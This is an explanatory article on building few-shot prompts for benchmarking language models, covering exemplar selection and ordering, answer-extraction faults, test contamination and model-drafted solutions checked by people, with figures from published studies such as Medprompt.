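# Building few-shot prompts for evaluation from example solutions written by a model and checked by a person

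## What a few-shot prompt is and how it affects a score

A few-shot prompt shows a language model a handful of solved problems and then a new problem to solve. People use such prompts to get better answers, and researchers also use them to measure how good a model is. They usually report the share of questions the model gets right on a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions with known answers. The solved problems are then part of the measurement. Often another model writes them and a person checks its work.

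### A small prompt, taken apart

This invented prompt contains two solved arithmetic problems and one test question:

```
Solve each problem. End with a line that gives the final answer.

Problem: A library cart holds 48 books. A volunteer shelves 19 of
them, then puts 7 returned books on the cart. How many books are on
the cart now?
Solution: Shelving 19 books leaves 48 - 19 = 29. Adding the 7
returned books gives 29 + 7 = 36.
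Final answer: 36

Problem: Pencils come in boxes of 12. A teacher buys 5 boxes and
hands out 34 pencils. How many pencils are left?
Solution: The 5 boxes hold 5 * 12 = 60 pencils. Handing out 34
leaves 60 - 34 = 26.
Final answer: 26

Problem: A baker makes 6 trays of 15 rolls and sells 52 rolls. How
many rolls are left?
Solution:
```

Each question with its solution is an *exemplar*. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting terms and techniques, gives "shot" as another word for exemplar, which is where "few-shot" comes from. The exemplars in one prompt, in a fixed order, make up the *exemplar set*, and their number is the *shot count*, here two. A *zero-shot* prompt has no exemplars, only the test question and perhaps an instruction. The sentences that lead to an exemplar's answer ("The 5 boxes hold...") are its *rationale*. The *template* is the text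 that stays the same when the problems change: the opening instruction, the labels, the blank lines and the words "Final answer:".

The model continues the text from where the prompt ends. A successful response states that 6 × 15 = 90 and 90 − 52 = 38, and ends with "Final answer: 38". A short program then looks for the number after "Final answer:" and compares it with the known answer. This step is *answer extraction*, and it can fail even when the arithmetic is right. If a model writes "so 38 rolls remain" and stops, it has solved the problem, but a program with a strict extraction rule finds no answer and marks it wrong.

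The notation in Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, is convenient. Write $x_i$ for the question of exemplar $i$, $t_i$ for its rationale and $y_i$ for its answer. A dot places one piece of text after another, so a whole exemplar is $e_i = x_i \cdot t_i \cdot y_i$. The sign $\|$ joins one exemplar to the next. With $k$ exemplars the prompt is

$$p = e_1 \,\|\, e_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, e_k$$

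The model receives $p \,\|\, x_{test}$ and has to produce both $t_{test}$ and $y_{test}$. The formula leaves out the template. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, although Schulhoff and colleagues warn that "learn" may be misleading, since the exemplars may only specify a task the model could already do.

### From answers alone to worked solutions

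Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularized the method in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They tested the model with no exemplars, with one, and with as many as its input could hold, typically 10 to 100. For every test question, they drew new exemplars at random from the benchmark's training set. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no exemplars to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The gain was larger on WebQuestions, also factual, where accuracy rose from 14.4% to 25.3% to 41.5%. They suggest this may be because the style of those questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model.

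Those exemplars paired a question directly with its answer, with no $t_i$ in between. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning. *Chain-of-thought prompting* now means any prompting in which the model writes out reasoning before its answer, with or without exemplars that show how. Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used the same eight for four benchmarks of arithmetic word problems. On the hardest of these, GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems that take several steps, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. For most models under 10 billion parameters, chains of thought made results worse. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI's Codex, another model of that period, scored 19.7% on GSM8K with bare answers in the exemplars and 65.6% with chains of thought.

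A rationale can also be a program. The pencil problem then looks like this:

```
pencils_per_box = 12
boxes_bought = 5
pencils_handed_out = 34
answer = boxes_bought * pencils_per_box - pencils_handed_out
```

The evaluated model writes similar code for the test question, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer. Gao and colleagues therefore leave the answers out of the exemplars, so each one consists only of $x_i \cdot t_i$. Their program-aided method raised accuracy on their arithmetic benchmarks. *Identifiers* are the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and classes, such as `boxes_bought`.

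In programming benchmarks, the answer is a program, which the evaluator runs against a set of tests. The usual score is *pass@1*, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes the tests.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How much exemplars matter depends on the kind of model. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. An *instruction-tuned model* has been trained further on requests and good responses, so it can follow a plain instruction. A *reasoning model* has been trained to write long reasoning before its answer, so the prompt doesn't need to show it how. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all three kinds in one family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained a base model, then developed it separately into an Instruct version that answers directly and a Think version that writes a reasoning trace first.

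The same model can belong to both of the last two kinds. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss family of open models in which the user can turn thinking on for a given request. The 8-billion-parameter model scores 78.5% on GSM8K with thinking off and 85.7% with it on, so readers need to know the setting as well as the model to tell what was measured.

Exemplars are the most direct way to show a base model that an answer should follow, what it should look like and where it should stop. Instruction-tuned models depend on exemplars less and also follow them less reliably. *Watch Your Steps* (2024), a study of structured chains of thought, found that such models did not always copy the exemplars' answer format, so its prompts included an explicit instruction to end with a "Final answer" line. Strong reasoning models may not need exemplars at all. Xu and colleagues warn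 that the usual settings of evaluation software, including few-shot prompts, suit base models and understate the performance of later ones. Thinking models are affected most, because the software cuts their long answers short or the extraction rule misses the result.

Few-shot prompts are still in regular use. The benchmark settings that Xu and colleagues published in October 2026 include two to eight examples for many tests of mathematics, reasoning and code.

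### What a score is a score of

A score such as "82% on GSM8K" depends on the model, the method (direct answers, chain of thought or programs), the exemplar set, the template and the answer extraction. Changing any one of these can change the score.

Suppose model M is tested on 200 problems, most of which need three or four steps. With the library and pencil exemplars, it gets 164 right, or 82%. The evaluator then replaces those two exemplars with one-step problems such as "Ana has 3 apples and buys 4 more", each with a one-line rationale, and changes nothing else. M copies the shorter pattern, skips steps on the longer problems and gets 148 right, or 74%. Suppose another model, N, scores 78% with the original exemplars. A table comparing M's 74% with N's 78% would rank N higher, although M leads by four points when both models are given the original prompt.

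Real differences can be larger than that. In a study by Wei and colleagues, three co-authors independently wrote rationales for the same exemplar questions. One task described a coin that starts heads up, listed who flipped it and who did not, and asked whether it was still heads up. Accuracy was 99.6% with one writer's rationales and 71.4% with another's, compared with 50.0% with no rationales. Because the questions were the same, the 28-point difference comes from the writing. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write exemplars that worked, but a third wrote some that let the model solve the task perfectly.

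The coin task looks like an extreme case, though. On arithmetic, every writer's exemplars beat exemplars that gave only answers by a large margin, and so did exemplars sampled at random from GSM8K's training set. The order of exemplars can also change a score, so it counts as part of the exemplar set. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which reordering the same exemplars raised GPT-3's score on a sentiment classification test from 54.3% to 93.4%, but they found that order had little effect on most of their own tasks. It is hard to know in advance how sensitive a given task will be to such changes.

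Published tables have a milder form of the same problem. Xu and colleagues report 66.2% on GSM8K for their 8-billion-parameter base model and 78.5% for the finished model with thinking off. They give base models five exemplars as plain text and finished models eight exemplars laid out as a conversation. This is reasonable, since each kind of model gets a prompt that suits it, but the 12-point gap then combines the effects of the extra training and the prompt, and readers can't separate the two from those numbers.

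### What exemplars convey

An example in the prompt can raise a score by showing the model the form of the answer, showing it a way to solve the problem, or giving it facts about the task. The difference matters because a model could gain ten points on an arithmetic test by learning where to put its answer, without getting better at arithmetic.

The clearest example of exemplars showing a model what form its answer should take comes from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Without exemplars, nothing indicates that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives weight to longer continuations that would be good English. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises with several exemplars, and GPT-3 scored 86.4%, compared with 76.2% with none. The zero-shot prompt had a different layout, so the exemplars may not account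 for the whole gain. With a single exemplar, the score was 72.5%, lower than with none. Brown and colleagues guess that models need several exemplars to recognize the pattern.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in exemplars with random ones, and performance dropped only marginally. Performance depended more on whether the exemplars showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. This is good evidence that much of the benefit can come from the form of the exemplars. These exemplars only paired an input with a label, however, so the result does not show that errors inside a long rationale are equally harmless.

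When exemplars include rationales, what they show about how to solve the problem seems to matter a good deal. Wei and colleagues tried exemplars in which the reasoning came after the answer. A model that copies this layout gives its answer before working through the problem, and it did about as well as with no reasoning. This suggests that rationales do more than bring up relevant knowledge, which should help about as much in either position. Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to test whether the extra computation alone would help, and it did not.

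Facts about the task are easier to overlook. An exemplar can show whether north counts as positive on a map or whether a tomato counts as a vegetable, and a wrong exemplar gives the model false information. *Watch Your Steps* corrected two errors in chain-of-thought exemplars taken from earlier work: a set of coordinates with positive and negative swapped, and a film title split across two answer options. A set of exemplars can also mislead without containing any error. Several "yes" answers in a row can push a model towards "yes", which is how Wei and colleagues explain the effect of exemplar order on the coin task. Both exemplars in the small prompt above use every number in their questions, and a model might do the same on test questions that contain irrelevant numbers.

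### A model drafts, a person checks

Wei and colleagues wrote their exemplars themselves, partly because most of the benchmarks came with test questions only. They also suggested that a language model could write the chains of thought, and evaluators now do this. The model that writes the exemplar solutions is the *author model*, the model under test is the *evaluated model*, and the person who accepts, corrects or rejects the drafts is the *checker*. In outline the work goes like this:

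1. The evaluator picks the exemplar questions and keeps them out of the test.
2. The author model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
3. The checker compares each answer with the known one and reads the steps that lead to it.
4. The evaluator puts the accepted solutions into the template and fixes their order.
5. The evaluated model answers every test question with those exemplars in front of it, and the extraction program scores the results.

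*EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for shortening a model's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the exemplars, and people checked them for clarity and correctness. The team fixed one list of exemplars for each combination of benchmark and shot count (1, 4, 8 and 12) and reused it word for word across all methods and evaluated models, so that differences in exemplars could not be mistaken for differences between methods.

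The best reason to have a model write the example solutions is that many benchmarks supply only answers. CommonsenseQA and LogiQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, give the correct option without explaining it. Some of the mathematics datasets used in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (2025) also lacked solutions, so Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues had GPT-4 write them from a zero-shot prompt, then inspected both the reasoning and the final result.

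The other reason to have a model draft the solutions is to save work, though this is a weak reason for a single benchmark. Wei and colleagues describe the work of writing a few rationales by hand as minimal, and eight short arithmetic solutions take perhaps an hour. A model saves more work when an evaluation covers dozens of benchmarks, needs the same problems solved both in prose and in code, or uses solutions that each run to a page. Most of the remaining human effort then goes into checking the drafts.

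## Deciding whether to use examples, and which

Before building an exemplar set, an evaluator should find out whether the evaluated model needs one. Exemplars take work to write and check, they make every prompt longer, and they sometimes lower the score. Base models usually need them. Instruction-tuned models need them only for some tasks, and grade-school arithmetic no longer seems to be one of those.

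### The GSM8K scoring fault

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), Cheng, Pan and colleagues compared prompts with and without examples. They tested instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, on the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MATH (5,000 high-school competition problems). In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around it. For the first comparison, they used the eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022.

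Exemplars at first seemed to help on GSM8K, but only because of how the answers were extracted. The evaluation software, OpenCompass, takes the last number in a response as the answer, even if the model wrote `\boxed{6}` earlier. In one case the correct answer was 6 and OpenCompass extracted 12. Exemplars hid this fault because each one ended with "So the answer is" and the boxed number, so a model that copied the ending put its answer last.

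Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number inside the box, and zero-shot accuracy rose above that of every other setting. That comparison slightly favors zero-shot, because only the zero-shot scores were corrected. Their next experiment applied the corrected extraction to every prompt, so it is better evidence. They chose eight exemplars from each benchmark's training set using seven methods, which ranged from random choice to algorithms that select complex, similar or varied problems. For most models and methods, accuracy was about the same as with no exemplars, or lower. The exceptions were tiny. In a few settings, choosing complex problems beat zero-shot on GSM8K by about 0.2 points, or about three questions. On MATH, nearly every exemplar set they tried at different shot counts did worse than no exemplars.

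To see what the exemplars had contributed under the old extraction rule, the team also blanked out the exemplar questions, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase. Accuracy fell at each step and ended at the zero-shot level, though the closing phrase alone kept part of the gain. They conclude that for strong models, exemplars mainly align the output format.

Exemplars do help weak models. Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B, improved significantly with them even under the corrected extraction. Cheng and colleagues take this as a gain in reasoning, since the new rule no longer penalizes text after the box. That is plausible, though a weak model may also leave out the box entirely, and exemplars would make that less likely. Size is a poor guide to which models need exemplars, since Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without them and the older 7B models needed them.

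The team also argues that strong models largely ignore exemplars. Replacing half the words with "XXX" made little difference to most Qwen2.5 results. But "ignore" is probably too strong. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of those questions were the same. So the exemplars did change the model's answers, even though the number of errors barely changed.

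Examples written by stronger models did somewhat better than the traditional ones, but seldom better than no examples. These results all come from mathematics, where the question usually makes clear what counts as a right answer. Examples can help more when the right answer depends on a convention the model can't guess.

### How many exemplars

Two studies from 2026 varied the shot count on four-label classification tasks. Both report macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. The F1 for each label combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of items belonging to that label that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

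Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. These are the scores at each shot count:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
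| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B's performance went from poor to good with one example, then collapsed with eight. The two largest Llama models did best with no examples. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gained a few points from examples, but those gains could be due to chance, and Dwivedi and Soni estimate that confirming them would take at least 700 articles.

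The shapes of these curves may depend on more than the number of exemplars. The study doesn't repeat each shot count with several exemplar sets, so a dip at three exemplars may come from those particular exemplars. A prompt with fewer than four exemplars also can't show all four labels. That might explain some of the losses at low counts, although Llama 4 Scout did as badly with eight exemplars as with one.

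Answer extraction was a problem here too, in the opposite direction from GSM8K. The original extraction program found no label in 19.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses with no exemplars, and in 76% with five. Correcting the program raised the model's five-exemplar score from 0.256 to 0.785. An evaluator who checks extraction only on zero-shot output would miss most of this fault. The corrected program may still lower the model's score, because it accepts the first topic name in a response. A response that mentions business before settling on World counts as Business. Responses were also limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for an answer if the model explains itself first. Some of the remaining drop for Llama 3.3 70B may therefore be another extraction problem.

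Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, asked six models what kind of care a patient's message called for: self-care, a scheduled visit, urgent review by a clinician, or an emergency referral. The prompt with four exemplars had one for each label. The prompt with 12 kept those four and added two more per label, which is a good design because the larger set differs from the smaller one only by what it adds. They tested on 300 messages:

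| Model | 0 | 4 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.374 | 0.422 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.375 | 0.351 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.362 | 0.332 | 0.404 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.246 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.350 | 0.342 | 0.370 |

All six models scored higher with 12 exemplars than with none, but four of them scored lower with 4 exemplars than with none. Those drops are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about five points either way for most of these scores. The average rose only from 0.351 with no exemplars to 0.356 with 4, so an evaluator who had stopped at 4 would have concluded that exemplars made no difference.

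Format can't explain much of the gain, because the extraction program failed on at most 2.7% of responses. A likelier reason is that the people who labelled the messages partly decided for themselves where to draw the line between "schedule a visit" and "urgent review". The prompt defined the labels, but examples can show where a definition stops applying. However, Zhou and Li chose clear cases as examples, and they suggest this may be why "urgent review" remained so hard to recognize.

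Sometimes a single exemplar gives most of the improvement. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested models on extracting labelled fields, such as the date and the total, from the text of scanned documents. On one set of receipts, Llama 3 8B recovered 65% of the field names with no exemplars and 99.8% with one, although the prompt had listed the four names it should use. On another set of receipts, Qwen2.5 7B did best with one exemplar and slightly worse with two and three.

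It makes sense to try a few shot counts, including zero, on the model and task in question, because these results don't support a general rule such as "use five".

### How much the choice of exemplars matters

If exemplars help, the next decision is which ones to use. An obvious idea is to have an expert pick them. Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested this with multiple-choice questions from medical exams and research. A panel of clinicians had chosen exemplars for each benchmark in an earlier project. The team compared those with five exemplars picked at random and got these accuracies for GPT-4, in percent:

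| Benchmark | Random | Chosen by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 5 options | 78.63 | 78.24 |
| MedQA, 4 options | 81.38 | 82.33 |
| MedMCQA | 72.36 | 71.36 |
| PubMedQA | 74.40 | 74.00 |

The random exemplars scored higher on three of the four benchmarks, by a point or less. On the five-option version of MedQA, the difference was five questions out of 1,273. Whether the prompt included exemplars mattered more than how they were chosen. Five random exemplars raised GPT-4's score from 74.71% to 78.63% on that benchmark and from 69.52% to 72.36% on MedMCQA. The model could output only valid option letters, so these gains can't come from easier answer extraction. On PubMedQA, however, GPT-4 lost 0.8 points with exemplars, and the older GPT-3.5 lost more than 11.

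The small difference between random and expert exemplars doesn't mean that any five exemplars will do. Nori and colleagues drew a new random set for every test question, so the random score is an average over very many sets, good and bad. It doesn't show how far a single set's score can fall from that average in either direction.

To measure that spread, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separated the choice of exemplars from their order. For each model and benchmark they built 10 exemplar sets and put each set in 10 orders, which gives a grid of 100 prompts. They ran every prompt on 500 test questions. Write $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$. The sensitivity to order is the standard deviation across the orders of one set, averaged over the sets. The sensitivity to selection is the standard deviation across the sets in one order, averaged over the orders:

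$$\text{order} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}) \qquad\qquad \text{selection} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

To make "the same order" meaningful for different sets of exemplars, Li and colleagues first sorted each set alphabetically (in classification tasks, by label and then by text). They then treated each order as a fixed reshuffling of the sorted list.

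Reordering the exemplars changed scores nearly as much as replacing them. Averaged over 15 models and seven benchmarks, the spread in accuracy was 0.0225 from selection and 0.0197 from order, or about two percentage points each. With a spread of that size, the best and worst of 10 sets would typically differ by six or seven points. Selection mattered only about 9% more than order in classification, but about 46% more in tasks where the model writes out a solution.

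Some of that spread would appear even if all the prompts were equally good, because almost any change to a prompt changes some answers. Llama 3.1 8B allows a rough estimate. In the GSM8K comparison by Cheng and colleagues, only one of its two prompts led to the right answer on 183 of 1,319 questions, a share of $d = 0.14$. If two equally good prompts differ in this way on a share $d$ of $n$ questions, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about

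$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.14}{2 \times 500}} \approx 0.012$$

for a test of 500 questions. Li and colleagues measured 0.011 for order and 0.015 for selection with the same model on GSM8K. The estimate is probably somewhat high, since two orders of the same exemplars should disagree less often than a prompt with exemplars and a prompt without. Still, it suggests that much of the order effect in this case is luck that wouldn't carry over to new questions.

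But on DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the same model had a spread of 0.088 from order and 0.132 from selection, which is too large to plausibly be chance. A few very unstable combinations like this one raise the averages, and it's hard to tell in advance which they will be.

### Why some studies find large effects and others find none

Anvari found large differences between exemplar sets even when every set had three examples. The task was to extract pairs of field names and values from scanned forms. An algorithm rated each training form for complexity, using features such as its length and number of pairs. Anvari drew 20 sets from these forms: five with simple forms, five with medium-complexity forms, five with complex forms and five with one of each. No form appeared in more than one set, and she chose all the sets before running any model on them.

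The score gives partial credit for each value. For Qwen2.5 7B, it averaged 0.515 with simple forms as examples, 0.579 with moderately complex ones, 0.551 with complex ones and 0.544 with a mixture. Without examples it was 0.552, and every set of simple forms scored lower than that, possibly because simple forms show short lists of pairs and the model then makes its own lists too short. The share of field names it recovered fell from 63% without examples to an average of 58% with the simple sets.

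The spread within one type was even larger than the differences between the averages. The five middling sets ranged from 0.537 to 0.618. Someone who drew the lowest would conclude that exemplars hurt Qwen slightly, while someone who drew the highest would report a gain of more than six points. Llama 3 8B improved with every set, scoring 0.359 without exemplars and above 0.52 with each of the 20 sets.

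Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found much less variation in a fact-checking task where a model judges whether a document supports a statement. Nine exemplars improved nearly every model they tried. They then built four replacement sets in the same way and ran them on four of the models. Every replacement set beat the zero-shot prompt on all four. GPT-4o scored 83.3 without exemplars and between 86.4 and 87.4 with the replacement sets, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 67.2 to between 73.4 and 75.1. The zero-shot and few-shot prompts came from different sources, so some of the gain may come from differences in their instructions.

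The studies varied different things, which helps reconcile their findings. Seo and colleagues built every set the same way, with three exemplars for each of three labels, so replacing a set changed the texts but kept the balance of labels and the style of reasoning. For classification, Li and colleagues also kept the balance fixed, at two exemplars per label. If label balance matters most, both studies would underestimate the harm a carelessly chosen set can do. Anvari deliberately varied the complexity of the exemplars, and with only three in the prompt, one unusual form makes up a third of the set.

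The form of the answer also matters. A model that picks one of four letters has little to copy from the exemplars. In form extraction, exemplars can influence how many pairs the model lists and what it calls each field, and a field name is scored as correct only if it matches the annotation apart from capitals, spacing and punctuation. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that selection has a larger effect when models write out solutions.

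Test size also explains part of the difference. Anvari's scores come from only 47 forms, so a few documents can noticeably move the average, while the fact-checking benchmark has 1,590 statements and the five-option MedQA test has 1,273 questions. Some of the eight-point range among the middling sets must be due to chance, but probably not all of it.

A sensible random set of examples with balanced labels is therefore probably good enough for a multiple-choice test. For long or structured answers, the evaluator should try several sets before trusting the score from any one.

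### When the model copies an answer

A model can copy an exemplar's answer as well as its method. The small prompt at the start has exemplars with the answers 36 and 26. Suppose a test question is also about boxes of pencils, but with different numbers, and the evaluated model copies the answer 26. This is usually marked wrong, but if the correct answer is also 26, the model gets a point for a problem it didn't solve.

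To check for copying, the evaluator can collect the wrong answers that match an exemplar's answer and rerun those questions with different exemplars. If the model now gives the new exemplars' answers, it is copying. Exemplars with varied and fairly unusual answers make copying easier to spot and reduce the chance that a copied answer is correct, so an exemplar whose answer is 0, 1 or 10 is a poor choice.

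Copying is harder to see when there are only a few possible answers, because a model that overuses the label "World" after seeing a World exemplar will often be right anyway. The evaluator can instead count how often the model uses each label with and without the exemplars. Seo and colleagues report such figures for statements whose support was ambiguous because the document left something out or only hinted at it. OpenAI's o1 judged 86.7% of these statements to be supported without exemplars and 60% with them. GPT-4o went from 83.3% to 66.7%. The exemplars may have taught the models a stricter standard, or the models may have copied the proportion of labels, since six of the nine exemplars had labels that the scoring treats as "not supported". Telling these explanations apart would require testing exemplar sets with different proportions of labels.

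Models can also copy the depth of an exemplar's reasoning. Cheng and colleagues report that exemplars led the Ministral model to follow oversimplified reasoning, which made the exemplars less useful. An exemplar set for a test of four-step problems should therefore contain some four-step solutions.

### Keeping test items out of the prompt

If a test question also appears as an exemplar, its answer is in the prompt and the model only has to repeat it. The simplest protection is to take exemplars from the training split of a benchmark, as Anvari and Dwivedi and Soni did. Zhou and Li had no ready-made split, so they divided their messages into separate groups for exemplars and testing before they began.

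Nori and colleagues took a riskier approach, drawing the exemplars for each test question from the remaining questions in the same dataset. No question could appear as its own exemplar, but a reworded version of it could. Drawing the random exemplars from the same collection as the test questions may also have given those exemplars a small advantage over the clinicians' set. This is another reason not to conclude from the comparison that expert choice is worthless.

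A search for identical text can miss overlap between benchmarks. The four-option and five-option versions of MedQA contain the same 1,273 questions, with one wrong option removed from the shorter version, so an exemplar from one version is a test question in the other. Seo and colleagues found duplicates within one of the benchmarks they had combined. Two arithmetic problems may differ only in their names and numbers. An exemplar is meant to share a method with the test question, but a near-copy can give away the whole solution. An evaluator should search for shared phrases, compare questions with the numbers masked, and read the closest matches.

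When a benchmark has only a test set, the exemplars must come from it. The evaluator then removes those questions from the test for every prompt and every model, including the zero-shot runs. Otherwise the scores are computed on different sets of questions.

### Choosing by the test score

Test answers can also leak into the choice of prompt even when the prompt contains no test questions. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 sets of examples on the test and reports the highest score. The winning set scored highest partly because it happened to suit the test questions, so the reported score is too high. This error tends to grow as the evaluator tries more sets.

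The work on exemplar order shows how large this error can be. Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders and recorded the average test accuracy, the test accuracy of the order that had done best on separate development questions, and the accuracy of the order that did best on the test itself. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and benchmark | Average order | Chosen on development questions | Chosen on the test |
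|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 65.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 58.9 | 61.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 7B, DBPedia | 84.7 | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DBPedia | 32.6 | 63.7 | 64.3 |

For Llama on GSM8K, choosing the order on the test appears to gain 3.8 points, but choosing it on the development questions gains only 1.1. For Gemma, the order chosen on the development questions did slightly worse than an average order, while choosing on the test would have shown an improvement. In the last row, the gain is real and very large, and choosing on the development questions captured nearly all of it. An evaluator who doesn't use the test answers to choose an order therefore loses little when some orders really are much better.

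Li and colleagues report that for tasks with written solutions, trying 64 to 100 example orders on development questions recovers over 95% of the best possible accuracy. The gain over an average order may be small, since the average order already reaches 94.5% of the best in the first row of the table. The orders that worked best on GSM8K also didn't transfer to MATH, where they gave 14.5% and an average order gave 14.8%.

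The same problem arises with shot counts. In their main comparison, Zhou and Li report each language model's score at whichever count did best on the 300 test messages. Picking the best of three noisy scores favours lucky ones, so those figures are probably a little too high. They also publish the results for every count, so readers can make a fairer comparison.

### A selection procedure

The procedure below uses three separate groups of questions: a pool for exemplars, development questions for choosing among prompts, and the test.

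1. **Divide the questions first.** Take the pool and the development questions from the training data if there is any. Remove near-copies across all three groups, including other versions of the same benchmark.

2. **Run the development questions without exemplars.** Give a clear instruction about the form of the answer. Read a sample of the responses next to what the extraction program took from them, especially those it marked wrong, and fix the program before going on.

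3. **Write down a rule for drawing exemplars.** For classification, it could require the same number from each label. For problems with worked solutions, it could require a range of difficulty and answers that all differ. Then draw about five sets at random within the rule and give each a random order.

4. **Check that the prompts fit.** One of Anvari's sets of complex forms was so long that the test document was cut short in all 47 cases with Qwen, and she had to leave that result out. The longest question needs to fit together with the longest exemplar set, with room left for the answer.

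5. **Compare a few shot counts on the development questions.** Zero, one per label and three per label is a reasonable start. Build the larger sets by adding to the smaller ones, and record the rate of extraction failures for every prompt.

6. **Choose, but ignore small differences.** Li and colleagues found that more than about 250 development questions brought little further improvement in choosing an order. With 250 questions and the rate of disagreement estimated above, two equally good prompts will often differ by two or three points. That is enough to catch a prompt that breaks the model, but too few to rank good ones. If no exemplar set clearly beats zero-shot, use zero-shot. If several sets are about equally good, take the first one drawn, or keep them all and average their scores.

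7. **Fix the prompt and run the test.** After this point the exemplars, their order and the shot count stay as they are. If the test reveals a fault in the extraction program, correct it and score all the saved responses again, for every prompt and every model.

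## Having a model write the example solutions

Once the evaluator has chosen the example questions, the author model can write the solutions. The evaluator still has to decide what to show the model, how many drafts to generate and which to keep. These decisions affect how the solutions read and can also change which problems end up in the prompt.

### Drafting and filtering

The model can write a solution from the question alone, or it can also see the correct answer and explain how to reach it. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) describes both methods. When the model sees only the question, the evaluator samples several solutions for each one and keeps those that end in the correct answer. A single draft is usually enough if the model also sees the answer.

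Supplying the answer saves computation and keeps hard questions in the pool, but a match with the answer key is then very weak evidence that the solution is correct. A model given 26 as the answer to the pencil problem can write plausible steps towards 26 even if it has misread the question. It may do the same when the key is wrong. A model given only the question would probably get a different answer from a wrong key, and the evaluator would notice the mismatch.

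Some correct answers are lucky even when the model sees only the question. Suppose the author model reasons soundly on a share $s$ of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. A quarter of the guesses match the key, so among the accepted drafts the share that came from guessing is

$$\frac{(1-s)/4}{s + (1-s)/4}$$

This is 6% if $s$ is 0.8 and 27% if $s$ is 0.4. These figures are rough because models don't guess evenly when they fail, but the filter is clearly weakest on the questions the author model finds hardest. Taking more drafts makes this worse. A guesser has a 25% chance of matching the key with one draft, 76% with five and 94% with ten, so an evaluator who keeps sampling until something matches will nearly always get a match. Lucky matches are much rarer when the answer is a number the model has to work out. For multiple-choice questions, it is safer to take a few drafts, accept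 one only if most of them agree, and have a person read the steps.

### Medprompt

The best-known early example of this procedure is Medprompt, a method for answering medical exam questions that Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft presented in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* The team had earlier tested GPT-4 with simple prompts. For Medprompt, GPT-4 wrote the example solutions and was also the model being evaluated.

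For each training question, GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought and chose an option. If the option disagreed with the answer key, the team discarded the question. They also shuffled the options, generated a solution for each arrangement and kept only the correct ones. The paper's text describes giving GPT-4 the question and the correct answer, but its template and algorithm contain only the question. The template is more plausible, since the filter would remove little if GPT-4 had been given the answers.

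At test time, the program found the five stored questions most similar to the test question and put them in the prompt with GPT-4's solutions. GPT-4 then answered the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program took the most frequent answer. On the four-option version of MedQA, GPT-4 scored 90.2% with this method and 81.4% with five ordinary exemplars.

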